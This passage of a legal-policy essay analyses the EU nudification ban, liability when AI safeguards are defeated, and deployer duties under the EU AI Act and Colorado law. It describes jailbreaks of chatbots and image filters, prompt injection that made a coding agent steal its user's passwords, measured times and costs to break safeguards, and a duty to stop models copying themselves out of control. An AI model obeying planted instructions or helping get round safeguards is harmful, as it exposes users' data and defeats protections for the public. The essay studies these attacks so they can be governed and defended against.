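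Recital 12 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows the first ban further by excluding cartoonish depictions and partial nudity that does not reveal intimate parts. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis, so a system that made only those would usually be outside the ban, even if the women objected. The women would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or the right to one's own image.

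### The wording that lawmakers turned down

The European Commission's original proposal for the amendment did not include this ban. Spain asked for one, and other governments responded in February, as the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records. Finland opposed new prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the package. Belgium supported the aim but also wanted to avoid a delay, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing EU law. Ireland wanted to prohibit systems that "enable the generation" of the material, but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

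A ban on every system that enables such images would have covered almost any good image generator, since a model that can draw people accurately can usually be trained or prompted to draw them naked. Recital 12 rules out such a broad ban by allowing providers to develop the technical capability.

In March the European Parliament proposed a broad ban with an exemption for systems that had effective safety measures. The final text instead makes the lack of "reasonable and adequate" measures part of the offence. This changes the standard and probably the burden of proof.

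### Three ways to break the ban

A provider breaks the ban if it puts a system on the EU market whose intended purpose is to make the banned material. As elsewhere in the Act, the provider's instructions and advertising are the main evidence of that purpose. An app for consenting adults can still be lawful, but Recital 12 calls for a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. A checkbox saying "I have permission" would hardly be reliable, because the user ticking it is the person most likely to lie about consent.

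A provider can also break the ban without that purpose if its system meets two conditions. The system's design, training, capabilities or user features must make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

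Foreseeability alone would exclude very little, because everyone in the industry knows that some users will ask for fake nudes and that some will get past a filter. The word "reproducible" narrows the condition. The Act doesn't define it, but a natural reading is that someone else with ordinary skill could follow the same steps and get the same kind of image.

Reproducibility is hard to judge because image generators are partly random. If a prompt defeats the filter once in 1,000 attempts on average, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one banned image (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>). At one cent per attempt, that would cost ten dollars. A provider would call the result a fluke, while a regulator could say that a cheap, reliable method exists. It seems fairer to judge reproducibility by the effort an ordinary user would need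 than by the success rate of one attempt.

Recital 12 counts safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. A provider that copies its competitors' filters therefore still fails if those filters don't work. The listed options include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. They also include "usage restrictions", but a line in a usage policy would hardly count as reliable prevention by itself.

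A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. An advertising agency that makes shoe adverts with a badly protected model does not break the ban, even if the model produces a nude by accident. The agency would break it by deliberately getting past a well-protected model's filters to make a fake nude of an actress.

The ban may not cover the typical offender in the Grok case, someone at home who wants to see an acquaintance undressed, because people who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count as deployers. A regulator could argue that posting the image publicly is no longer purely personal, as the EU's Court of Justice held about personal data on websites in *Lindqvist* (2003). Otherwise, these users are a matter for criminal law. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise making and publishing such images by June 2027.

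### Who has to prove what

An authority that wants to fine a provider generally has to prove the breach. Inadequate safeguards are part of the prohibition, so the authority must prove that the safeguards were inadequate and that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible. Parliament's version would have exempted providers with effective measures. A party that relies on an exemption usually has to show that it applies, so the provider would probably have had to prove that its measures were effective.

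The difference may be smaller in practice. Market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's documents, and the word "demonstrably" suggests that a company with no test results will struggle to defend its filters. An authority can also run the prompts itself. To act against a deployer, it must show purpose, and the deployer's prompts will often be the best evidence.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that individuals, such as the person pictured, may also complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court. A victim might cite the breach in a product liability claim, but only for the kinds of harm that the new directive covers.

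### General-purpose and open-weight models

The Act exempts many open-source AI systems from its rules, but not from Article 5. Several questions remain open even so.

The ban applies to AI systems, but under the Act a set of downloadable weights is a model. A developer that publishes only weights could argue that it has not put a system on the market and that whoever adds an interface is the provider. A developer that offers its own chat window could not argue this.

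Nobody yet knows what counts as a "significant" modification. Retraining a model on thousands of nude photos probably does. But users of open image models often download a small add-on file that someone else has trained, which makes a real technical change to the model yet takes minutes and no expertise to use. Many open models are exposed to the ban if significance depends on the user's effort, but few are if it depends on how much the model changes.

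Under Recital 12, corrective measures only have to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, which allows for developers that cannot recall their weights. Critics could fairly object that this lets a company reduce its duties by giving up control. The best answer is that the developer still has a duty to prevent the outcome, so one that cannot fix a model after release has more reason to clean its training data first.

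A provider might also claim that its system is exempt because it reached the EU market before 2 December. The Act defines "placing on the market" as the *first* time a system becomes available there. But this reading would exempt every existing app, and a duty to correct reported misuse makes little sense if the provider's responsibility ends on launch day. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

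### Three cases

An app that advertises "undress anyone" is plainly intended for the banned purpose. Its provider could remove the slogan and call the app a clothing try-on tool. That might avoid the rules on high-risk systems, which depend on the stated purpose, but it would not avoid the ban, because the app would still predictably produce nudes on request and do nothing to stop them.

The ban is harder to enforce than it is to classify apps under it. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on the afternoon the ban began, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The ten had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. One afternoon is weak evidence of how enforcement will go, but the fines may not deter small operators. The maximum is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever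 is higher, but small and medium-sized firms face whichever is lower (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A firm with a turnover of 2 million euros would therefore risk at most 140,000 euros. Authorities can still order its app off the market, and the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they do to keep such apps from spreading through their services.

Suppose a hosted general image model receives a million requests for banned images each month and its filters stop 99.9% of them. The remaining 1,000 images are foreseeable, and they are also reproducible if certain prompts keep getting past the filters. Whether the provider is in breach depends on its safeguards. Article 5 requires measures that "reliably prevent" the outcome, and it is doubtful that filters letting through 1,000 images a month do so. But under the recital a sufficient reduction is enough, and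 99.9% is a large reduction. The provider is probably not in breach if no competitor does clearly better and it closes the gaps it finds. It would probably be in breach if a known and affordable filter would have stopped 900 of the 1,000 images.

Grok in early January was a much easier case than this. Anyone could get the images with an ordinary request, so under the present rule a regulator could easily have shown that the outcome was reproducible, at least for the pictures that showed intimate parts. Since Grok is built into X, a very large platform, the Commission, not a national authority, would enforce the ban.

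If one user gets past the same model's filters once, that alone does not put the provider in breach, because it doesn't show that anyone could repeat it or that the safeguards as a whole were inadequate. An agency that did this to make a fake nude for a client has broken the ban. A teenager who did it at home probably hasn't, though a prosecutor may investigate.

The provider's position changes once it learns of the misuse. Suppose the woman in the picture reports it, along with the prompt. The provider now has a reported misuse to correct, and it can test in minutes whether the prompt still works. If other users can still make such images with that prompt a month later, the provider can no longer call the first one a fluke, and its failure to respond is evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The Act also does not say how quickly the provider must act.

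## Attacks on safeguards

An image generator's provider does not breach the EU ban just because one determined user gets past its filter once. For other harms, responsibility for a beaten safeguard depends partly on who beat it. The patient who invents a short story to get a dose from the clinic's bot (variant C) is also the person harmed. The stranger who plants text in a form (variant D) turns the bot against the clinic and its patients. A thief who copies a developer's model has no dealings with the clinic.

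### The patient and the short story

The developer could have trained the model to keep refusing when given such a simple excuse. The clinic could have sent every dose question to a nurse, whatever reason the patient gave, and the patient could have accepted the refusal.

Neither the AI Act nor US federal law defines a jailbreak, so lawyers have to fit it into older categories. The nearest US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or to go beyond the authorisation one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use that database, though not for that purpose. A patient who jailbreaks a medical chatbot they are entitled to use is in a similar position. The jailbreak could break the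 Act, however, if it opened other patients' records, which were never available to them.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Its fifth paragraph requires these systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit their vulnerabilities to change their use, outputs or performance. A developer could argue that a patient whom the clinic invited to use the bot is neither unauthorised nor a third party. Recital 76 supports this argument because it refers to "malicious" third parties. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) nevertheless find in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that jailbreaks fit best under cybersecurity.

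Winning that argument might not help the developer much. The fourth paragraph requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, including errors that arise when people interact with them. A wrong dose is an error. The fifth paragraph only requires protective measures appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act does not expect complete resistance to attack, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable.

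The clinic's patient could not rely on either paragraph today, because the bot is probably not high-risk and the rule does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The patient could still bring a product liability claim, though their own fault might reduce the award or defeat the claim.

### The stranger's planted text

Prompt injection works because a language model does not reliably separate its operator's instructions from the material it reads. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that developers may never remove this weakness completely. *Regulating AI Agents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which hidden instructions on a website made Google's Antigravity, a coding agent, steal its user's passwords and code.

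The stranger is the wrongdoer, but the clinic and the developer could both have limited the damage. The developer can train the model to resist such instructions, and the clinic can block the bot from sending patient records to outside addresses, which a booking bot has no need to do. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the makers of the underlying models have far more power than deployers to prevent misuse. That is true of malicious users, whom the developer can refuse or ban. But when someone hijacks a booking bot, the clinic's choice of permissions may matter more, because it determines what the attacker can reach.

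Article 15 covers this case more easily, since the stranger is plainly an unauthorised third party. It lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", though it doesn't mention prompt injection. Its duties fall on the provider. The AI Act requires a deployer of a high-risk system to follow the instructions for use, but not to anticipate hijacking. If the instructions don't cover permissions, the clinic could follow them and still give the bot far too much access.

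Data-protection law fills much of this gap. After hackers published tax data on millions of people in Bulgaria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that a break-in does not by itself prove poor security. But the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate, and it cannot escape liability merely because criminals caused the leak. If a booking bot leaked a patient's records, the clinic would therefore have to explain why it let the bot send them out, and the patient would not have to explain how the bot failed. The Court also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage.

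The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of connected products, may apply to the software's maker. It covers installed software and the remote services it needs. A bot inside a phone app would probably fall under it, while one that runs only on the clinic's website probably would not. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. From 11 December 2027, they must also ensure that their products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, and supply security updates. If a high-risk AI system meets these requirements, the law presumes that it also meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirement.

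The regulation ties its rule against any "known exploitable vulnerability" to the maker's own risk assessment, so an authority would sensibly ask whether the maker had kept the possible damage small. A strict reading would keep every product with a language model off the market, since all of them are somewhat open to prompt injection.

Under Article 13 of the product liability directive, a maker's liability does not shrink because a third party, such as an attacker, also helped cause the damage. If a patient proves that a defective bot caused €20,000 of damage, the maker owes all of it, even if the attacker was far more to blame. If the attacker is found, the maker can pursue him for a share. But the patient must first prove a defect and a kind of damage that the directive covers, and a successful attack doesn't prove a defect by itself.

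### The stolen model

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. The clinic and its patients can do nothing to prevent the theft, so that responsibility falls on the developer and the companies that host its computers.

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the machines that hold them. The EU's code of practice specifies access controls, encryption, simulated attacks, independent testing and protection against dishonest staff. Providers must also guard against a model copying itself out of their control. Developers of less capable models have no such duty under Article 55, though they still have an interest in protecting an expensive asset.

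Someone harmed by a thief's use of a stolen model would have a hard case against the developer. The product liability directive excuses a maker that never put the product on the market, which would cover a model stolen before release. In the US, the California cases on stolen vehicles suggest that the injured person could sue for negligence. A developer that knows foreign governments want its model is in a similar position to the workers who left an unlocked truck in a neighbourhood with many thieves. The injured person would still have to show that the harm came from the stolen copy and that better security would have stopped the theft, though a state intelligence service might have got in anyway.

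### When a company says it was attacked

Companies also use the word "attack" when they publicly explain their products' failures. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist messages, partly by repeating what users had written to it, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The next day Peter Lee, who led Microsoft's research division, apologised for the tweets. He still described a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, but he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it.

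Lee's second account was better. The users did want Tay to fail, so "attack" was accurate. But Microsoft had chosen to launch Tay on Twitter, where strangers were very likely to goad a bot that imitated them.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its complaint included more than 100 pages of examples in which OpenAI's models reproduced its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024). OpenAI said this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts, used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use, and fed the model parts of the articles.

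OpenAI said the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT but did not accuse it of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024). The Times's lawyer said the newspaper had simply used the products. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reports that the newspaper told the court it needed only the opening words or sentences of an article to get the rest. Both descriptions could be true of the same prompts, and the parties mainly disagreed about whether any ordinary reader would write them.

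That mattered particularly for the claim that OpenAI had helped its users infringe copyright, because the claim requires users who infringe. OpenAI and Microsoft relied on *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), in which a publisher's claim failed because the only infringer it could identify was its own lawyer, who had staged the copying. Judge Sidney Stein of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found the comparison unconvincing at that early stage. In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), he held that the examples, together with widely publicised cases of other users doing the same, made infringement by users plausible. His reasoning on this claim did not depend on whether the newspaper had hacked anything.

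The claim later failed for another reason. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony*, the newspaper would have had to show that OpenAI intended its users to infringe, and it dropped the claim (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI*, 2026). In August 2026 Judge Stein dismissed the claim and barred the newspaper from bringing it again (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026). The dismissal did not cover the claim that OpenAI itself had copied the articles.

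OpenAI had a point about evidence, whether or not "hack" was the right word. A tester who succeeds after thousands of attempts shows that a failure is possible, but not that ordinary users often encounter it. The number of attempts is therefore important in a lawsuit about what ordinary users do, but much less so when the danger is a deliberate attacker, who will also keep trying.

### How long safeguards last

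The best public evidence on these attacks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get models to give answers that the company's policy forbids. They look for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that they had found one in every system tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

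The time needed to break safeguards had grown, though. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests about biological weapons. An expert broke the first model's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second model's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, roughly 40 times as much effort. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer, and it did not measure whether the answers would have helped one.

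Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, so the comparison shows what a company can achieve when it tries hard. AISI often found it much easier to get models to answer other kinds of harmful request, sometimes without any jailbreak. Basic, widely available tricks worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort each company put into its safeguards.

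*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in that competition made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times. That is a success rate of only about 3%, but an attacker who can try again for free needs to succeed only once.

Evidence from 2026 on how well safeguards resist attack is mixed. In February AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the hours a person needs to break a system may no longer measure how safe it is. In July FAR.AI, a research organisation, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what it would cost an attacker to get four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break. The testers did not break Claude Fable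 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions, which does not show that nobody could. Still, the gap between competitors released at about the same time is large.

### Is a beatable safeguard reasonable care?

Negligence law requires reasonable precautions, not perfect ones, just as people use locks although burglars can pick them. Even if every safeguard can fail, it doesn't follow that releasing any model is careless, as an injured person's lawyer might argue, or that no particular failure proves anything, as the developer might argue. Whether a safeguard is reasonable depends on whom it has to stop and for how long.

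Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 patients a year try to talk a company's booking bots out of a refusal, and that 900 give up within ten minutes and all but five within seven hours. A safeguard that lasts ten minutes lets 100 patients through, while one that lasts seven hours lets through five. If each success causes an average loss of $2,000, the stronger safeguard prevents $190,000 more harm a year. A developer that could have added it for $50,000 but didn't looks careless about the 95 patients it would have stopped, but not necessarily about the other five.

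The same five successes are unacceptable if the answer helps someone build a biological weapon. A person planning to build one will spend seven hours to get that answer, and thousands of people could die. Reasonable care then calls for monitoring and limits on who gets access, and possibly for leaving the capability out of the model altogether. A safeguard that is good enough for a clinic's bot can therefore be inadequate for the model underneath it.

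What competitors do is strong evidence of reasonable care, but it doesn't settle the question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios lost their barges in a storm that a weather report would have warned them about. The owners argued that few tugs carried radios. Judge Learned Hand held them liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use. It has no legal force, but a claimant could use it to show that a missing defence was available and affordable. The developer could still reply that the defence blocks too many honest users.

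Developers and deployers who know that a safeguard can fail also have work to do after release. A careful developer watches for new jailbreaks and fixes them, so a filter that was reasonable in January may no longer be reasonable by December. A careful clinic assumes that someone will eventually hijack its bot and limits what the bot can access. Developers of open-weight models have to take most of their precautions before release, and one option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well on open models of proteins, though further training may undo the protection.

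AISI's measurements could also help courts decide when a jailbreak breaks the link between the developer and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defence only against sophisticated attacks, which would hardly include ten minutes with a published trick but would probably include a new method that took an expert a full working day.

### Attackers who mean well

Most of this evidence comes from people who attacked a system to report the result. AISI does this with the companies' consent. An academic or journalist who does it without consent breaks the same usage policies as a criminal does, and may lose their account or be sued.

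In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to make two promises to researchers who test their systems in good faith. The legal promise is not to sue over research that follows the company's rules for disclosing flaws. The technical promise is not to close researchers' accounts for doing that research, and universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies. Midjourney had banned co-author Reid Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its image generator reproduced scenes from films.

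US law only partly protects researchers. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy is about security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or dangerous medical advice, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. In 2024 the Library of Congress refused to exempt AI researchers from the copyright rule against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

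Companies fairly object that anyone caught extracting instructions for a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and that a published jailbreak also helps people who are not. This is a weak reason to refuse researchers a promise not to sue, because a company can check a researcher's conduct before deciding to sue. It is a better reason to limit a promise not to block their accounts, because the company has to decide within minutes whether to block an account and cannot see what its owner intends.

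Developers have mostly adopted a narrower measure than Longpre and colleagues proposed, paying selected testers. In August 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks, and in July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated the biology safeguards of its ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's testers had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public might never learn what they found. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not sue over it.

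The EU's code of practice comes closest to the original proposal. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must not misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and must follow the company's disclosure procedure. But the promise covers only evaluators the company has given access to, so it does little for outsiders who test a model without asking.

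Uninvited researchers may soon matter more. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models, and that this was Anthropic's second refusal within a month. If official testers cannot examine a model before its release, an uninvited researcher may be the first person outside the company to find out how easily its safeguards fail.

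## When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

Most deployers put an AI system on a website or give it to their staff without attacking or rebuilding it. They are responsible for how they use it and for what it tells their customers. In some situations, EU law also treats the deployer as if it had built the system. A different rule takes effect in Colorado on 1 January 2027.

### Ordinary use

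In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement discounts. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual rule, which did not allow bereavement refunds after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes.

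In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on.

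The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was tiny. But the reasoning follows ordinary law and would apply to most businesses with a chatbot. It could help the patient in variant A, where the clinic's bot booked Thursday instead of Tuesday. Courts are reluctant to compensate people for purely financial losses, but misrepresentation is an established exception. If the bot had confirmed Tuesday in the chat, the patient could argue that they lost a day's pay by relying on false information from the clinic. Whether the clinic could then recover the money from the developer would depend on their contract.

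Article 26 of the EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anything goes wrong, but only to deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign trained people with enough authority to oversee the system. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell their workers before using such a system on them, and job applicants must also be told when one is involved in decisions about them.

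A provider has far more duties than a deployer, and they would be expensive for a company that thought it was only a deployer. A provider must manage risk, check the training data for bias, write the technical documentation, test accuracy and security, run a quality-management system, assess whether the system complies with the Act, and register it in an EU database.

### How Article 25 turns a deployer into a provider

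Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer, distributor, importer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they rebrand it, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the simplest case. If a staffing agency licenses a high-risk tool for ranking job applicants and sells it to clients under the agency's own name, the agency becomes the provider, even if it has not changed any code. The agency and the original maker can agree by contract to divide the duties differently, an option that Article 25 mentions only for rebranding.

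A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first compliance assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The system must have been high-risk before the change and remain so afterwards. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) in a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and others. The paper gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's human-resources department later uses the tool to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would become the provider.

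Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page. Any of these could change who gets an interview. Whether they count as substantial depends largely on how the vendor described the permitted changes in its first assessment. A narrow description makes its customers more likely to take on the developer's duties. CERRE also suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

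The third situation matters most for general-purpose chatbots. A company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk when it wasn't before. CERRE gives the clear example of a company that connects to a general-purpose system, supplies a job description and a batch of CVs, and has the system return a ranked shortlist. The company has built a recruitment tool without training a model.

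The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes, so a deployer that ignores the manual could argue that it has misused the system without changing its intended purpose. If that argument always succeeded, Article 25 would have almost no effect on deployers, and the companies that depart furthest from the manual would benefit most. A more sensible test is whether the deployer has set the system up for a new job. Written instructions to staff, a stored prompt for ranking candidates and a line in the hiring procedure would all be evidence of this. A one-off experiment by an employee would be much weaker evidence.

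Once a company becomes the new provider, the original one stops being the provider of that system, though it remains the provider of the versions its other customers use. It must also help the new provider, and the European Union's 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

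The European Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, but in June 2026 CERRE described them as still forthcoming. The Commission's draft on high-risk classification covers how a provider should describe its system's purpose, but a deployer still has to work out for itself when it has changed that purpose.

### Modifying the model itself

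The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, and a company that retrains someone else's model may take on those duties too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), it does so if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough measure, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for any other general-purpose model.

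Suppose a developer trained a 100-billion-parameter model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which makes the threshold 10<sup>25</sup>. A hospital group retrains the model on 100 million tokens (pieces of words) from its own documents. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the retraining uses about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>. The group would need to do roughly 170,000 times as much training to reach the threshold. Hardly any deployer will come close, and one that reached it would have model duties only for its own modification.

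The threshold does not cover high-risk systems, however. A company can become the provider of a high-risk recruitment tool by writing a prompt, without using any computing power for training.

### Colorado's rule

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) on 14 May 2026, according to ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026). The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 that affect access to education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare or essential public services. It covers technology that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people.

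Developers have to give deployers a description of the system's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and limitations, along with instructions for human review. Most of the other duties fall on deployers. They must tell people that they use such a system, and after an unfavourable decision they have 30 days to explain the system's role in it. The person affected can then ask to correct wrong data and to have a trained human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. Most of this would not apply to the clinic's booking bot, because routine scheduling doesn't count as a consequential decision and the law exempts most healthcare providers from these duties except when they are hiring.

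If someone sues over discrimination under state law, the court decides how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer had intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. A help page that shows a manager ranking candidates would probably be enough to meet this condition. A developer that could easily predict a use, or even knew about it, is not liable under this provision if it had done none of those six things.

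The law also voids contract terms that make one party pay for the other's own discrimination. But a developer that met its documentation duties can still hold a customer to such a term if the customer used the system in a way the developer had not provided for.

The law has a separate exemption for chatbots. A tool that answers questions in ordinary language qualifies if nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for consequential decisions, and if a usage policy forbids using its output for them. As under the Commission's draft, a developer cannot rely on a clause in its terms while its advertising promotes the forbidden use. ZwillGen expects most general-purpose chatbots to qualify.

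The law replaced one from 2024 that never took effect. The earlier version required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. The legislature removed all of these duties. It also required developers to describe a system's "intended uses" instead of its "reasonably foreseeable uses". Developers gained less from the revision than this change suggests, because their duty of care under the old law was already limited to risks from intended and contracted uses.

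Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new notice and review duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if it involves an elderly person. Companies usually have 60 days to fix a violation first. The details could still change. The attorney general has to issue rules by 1 January 2027, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) reported in May that the plaintiffs in a pending lawsuit against the old law might extend their challenge to the new one.

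### Suing the vendor

Derek Mobley's case shows why vendors wanted a limit like Colorado's. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. He says they all rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, in a federal court in California.

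Workday answered that its customers make the hiring decisions. US anti-discrimination law covers employers and their agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. His complaint alleged that employers had handed a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and recommending others, to Workday's software. The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet or an email program, whose maker takes over none of the employer's judgement. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose.

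In May 2025 she allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over can join. In July 2025 she included applicants assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought the year before. The number of possible members is very large, since Workday had told the court that its software was involved in about 1.1 billion rejections. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

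The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under data-protection law in *SCHUFA* (2023). A German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks decided who got a loan. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. In both cases the supplier could not avoid responsibility just because another company formally made the final decision.

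Colorado's limit applies to claims under state anti-discrimination law, so it would not protect a vendor from a federal claim like Mobley's. It also would not have helped Workday much under state law, because Workday sells its software for hiring. A developer of a general assistant is in a stronger position if it has told employers not to use the assistant for hiring, because it would be odd to call the developer their agent for that task.

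### The recruiter and the general assistant

Suppose a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. A recruiter first uses it to correct the spelling and layout of CVs before a manager reads them. The next month 200 people apply for one accounting job. The recruiter asks the assistant to rank them and invites the top 20 for interviews. It ranks a well-qualified 58-year-old at number 140, and she never hears back.

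Polishing creates few duties in the EU or Colorado. If the assistant changes only the wording and layout, it does not become a recruitment system in the EU, because it is not selecting or evaluating anyone. Colorado excludes tools that a person uses only to draft or organise information for administrative review, as well as summaries that contain no score, ranking or recommendation affecting the outcome.

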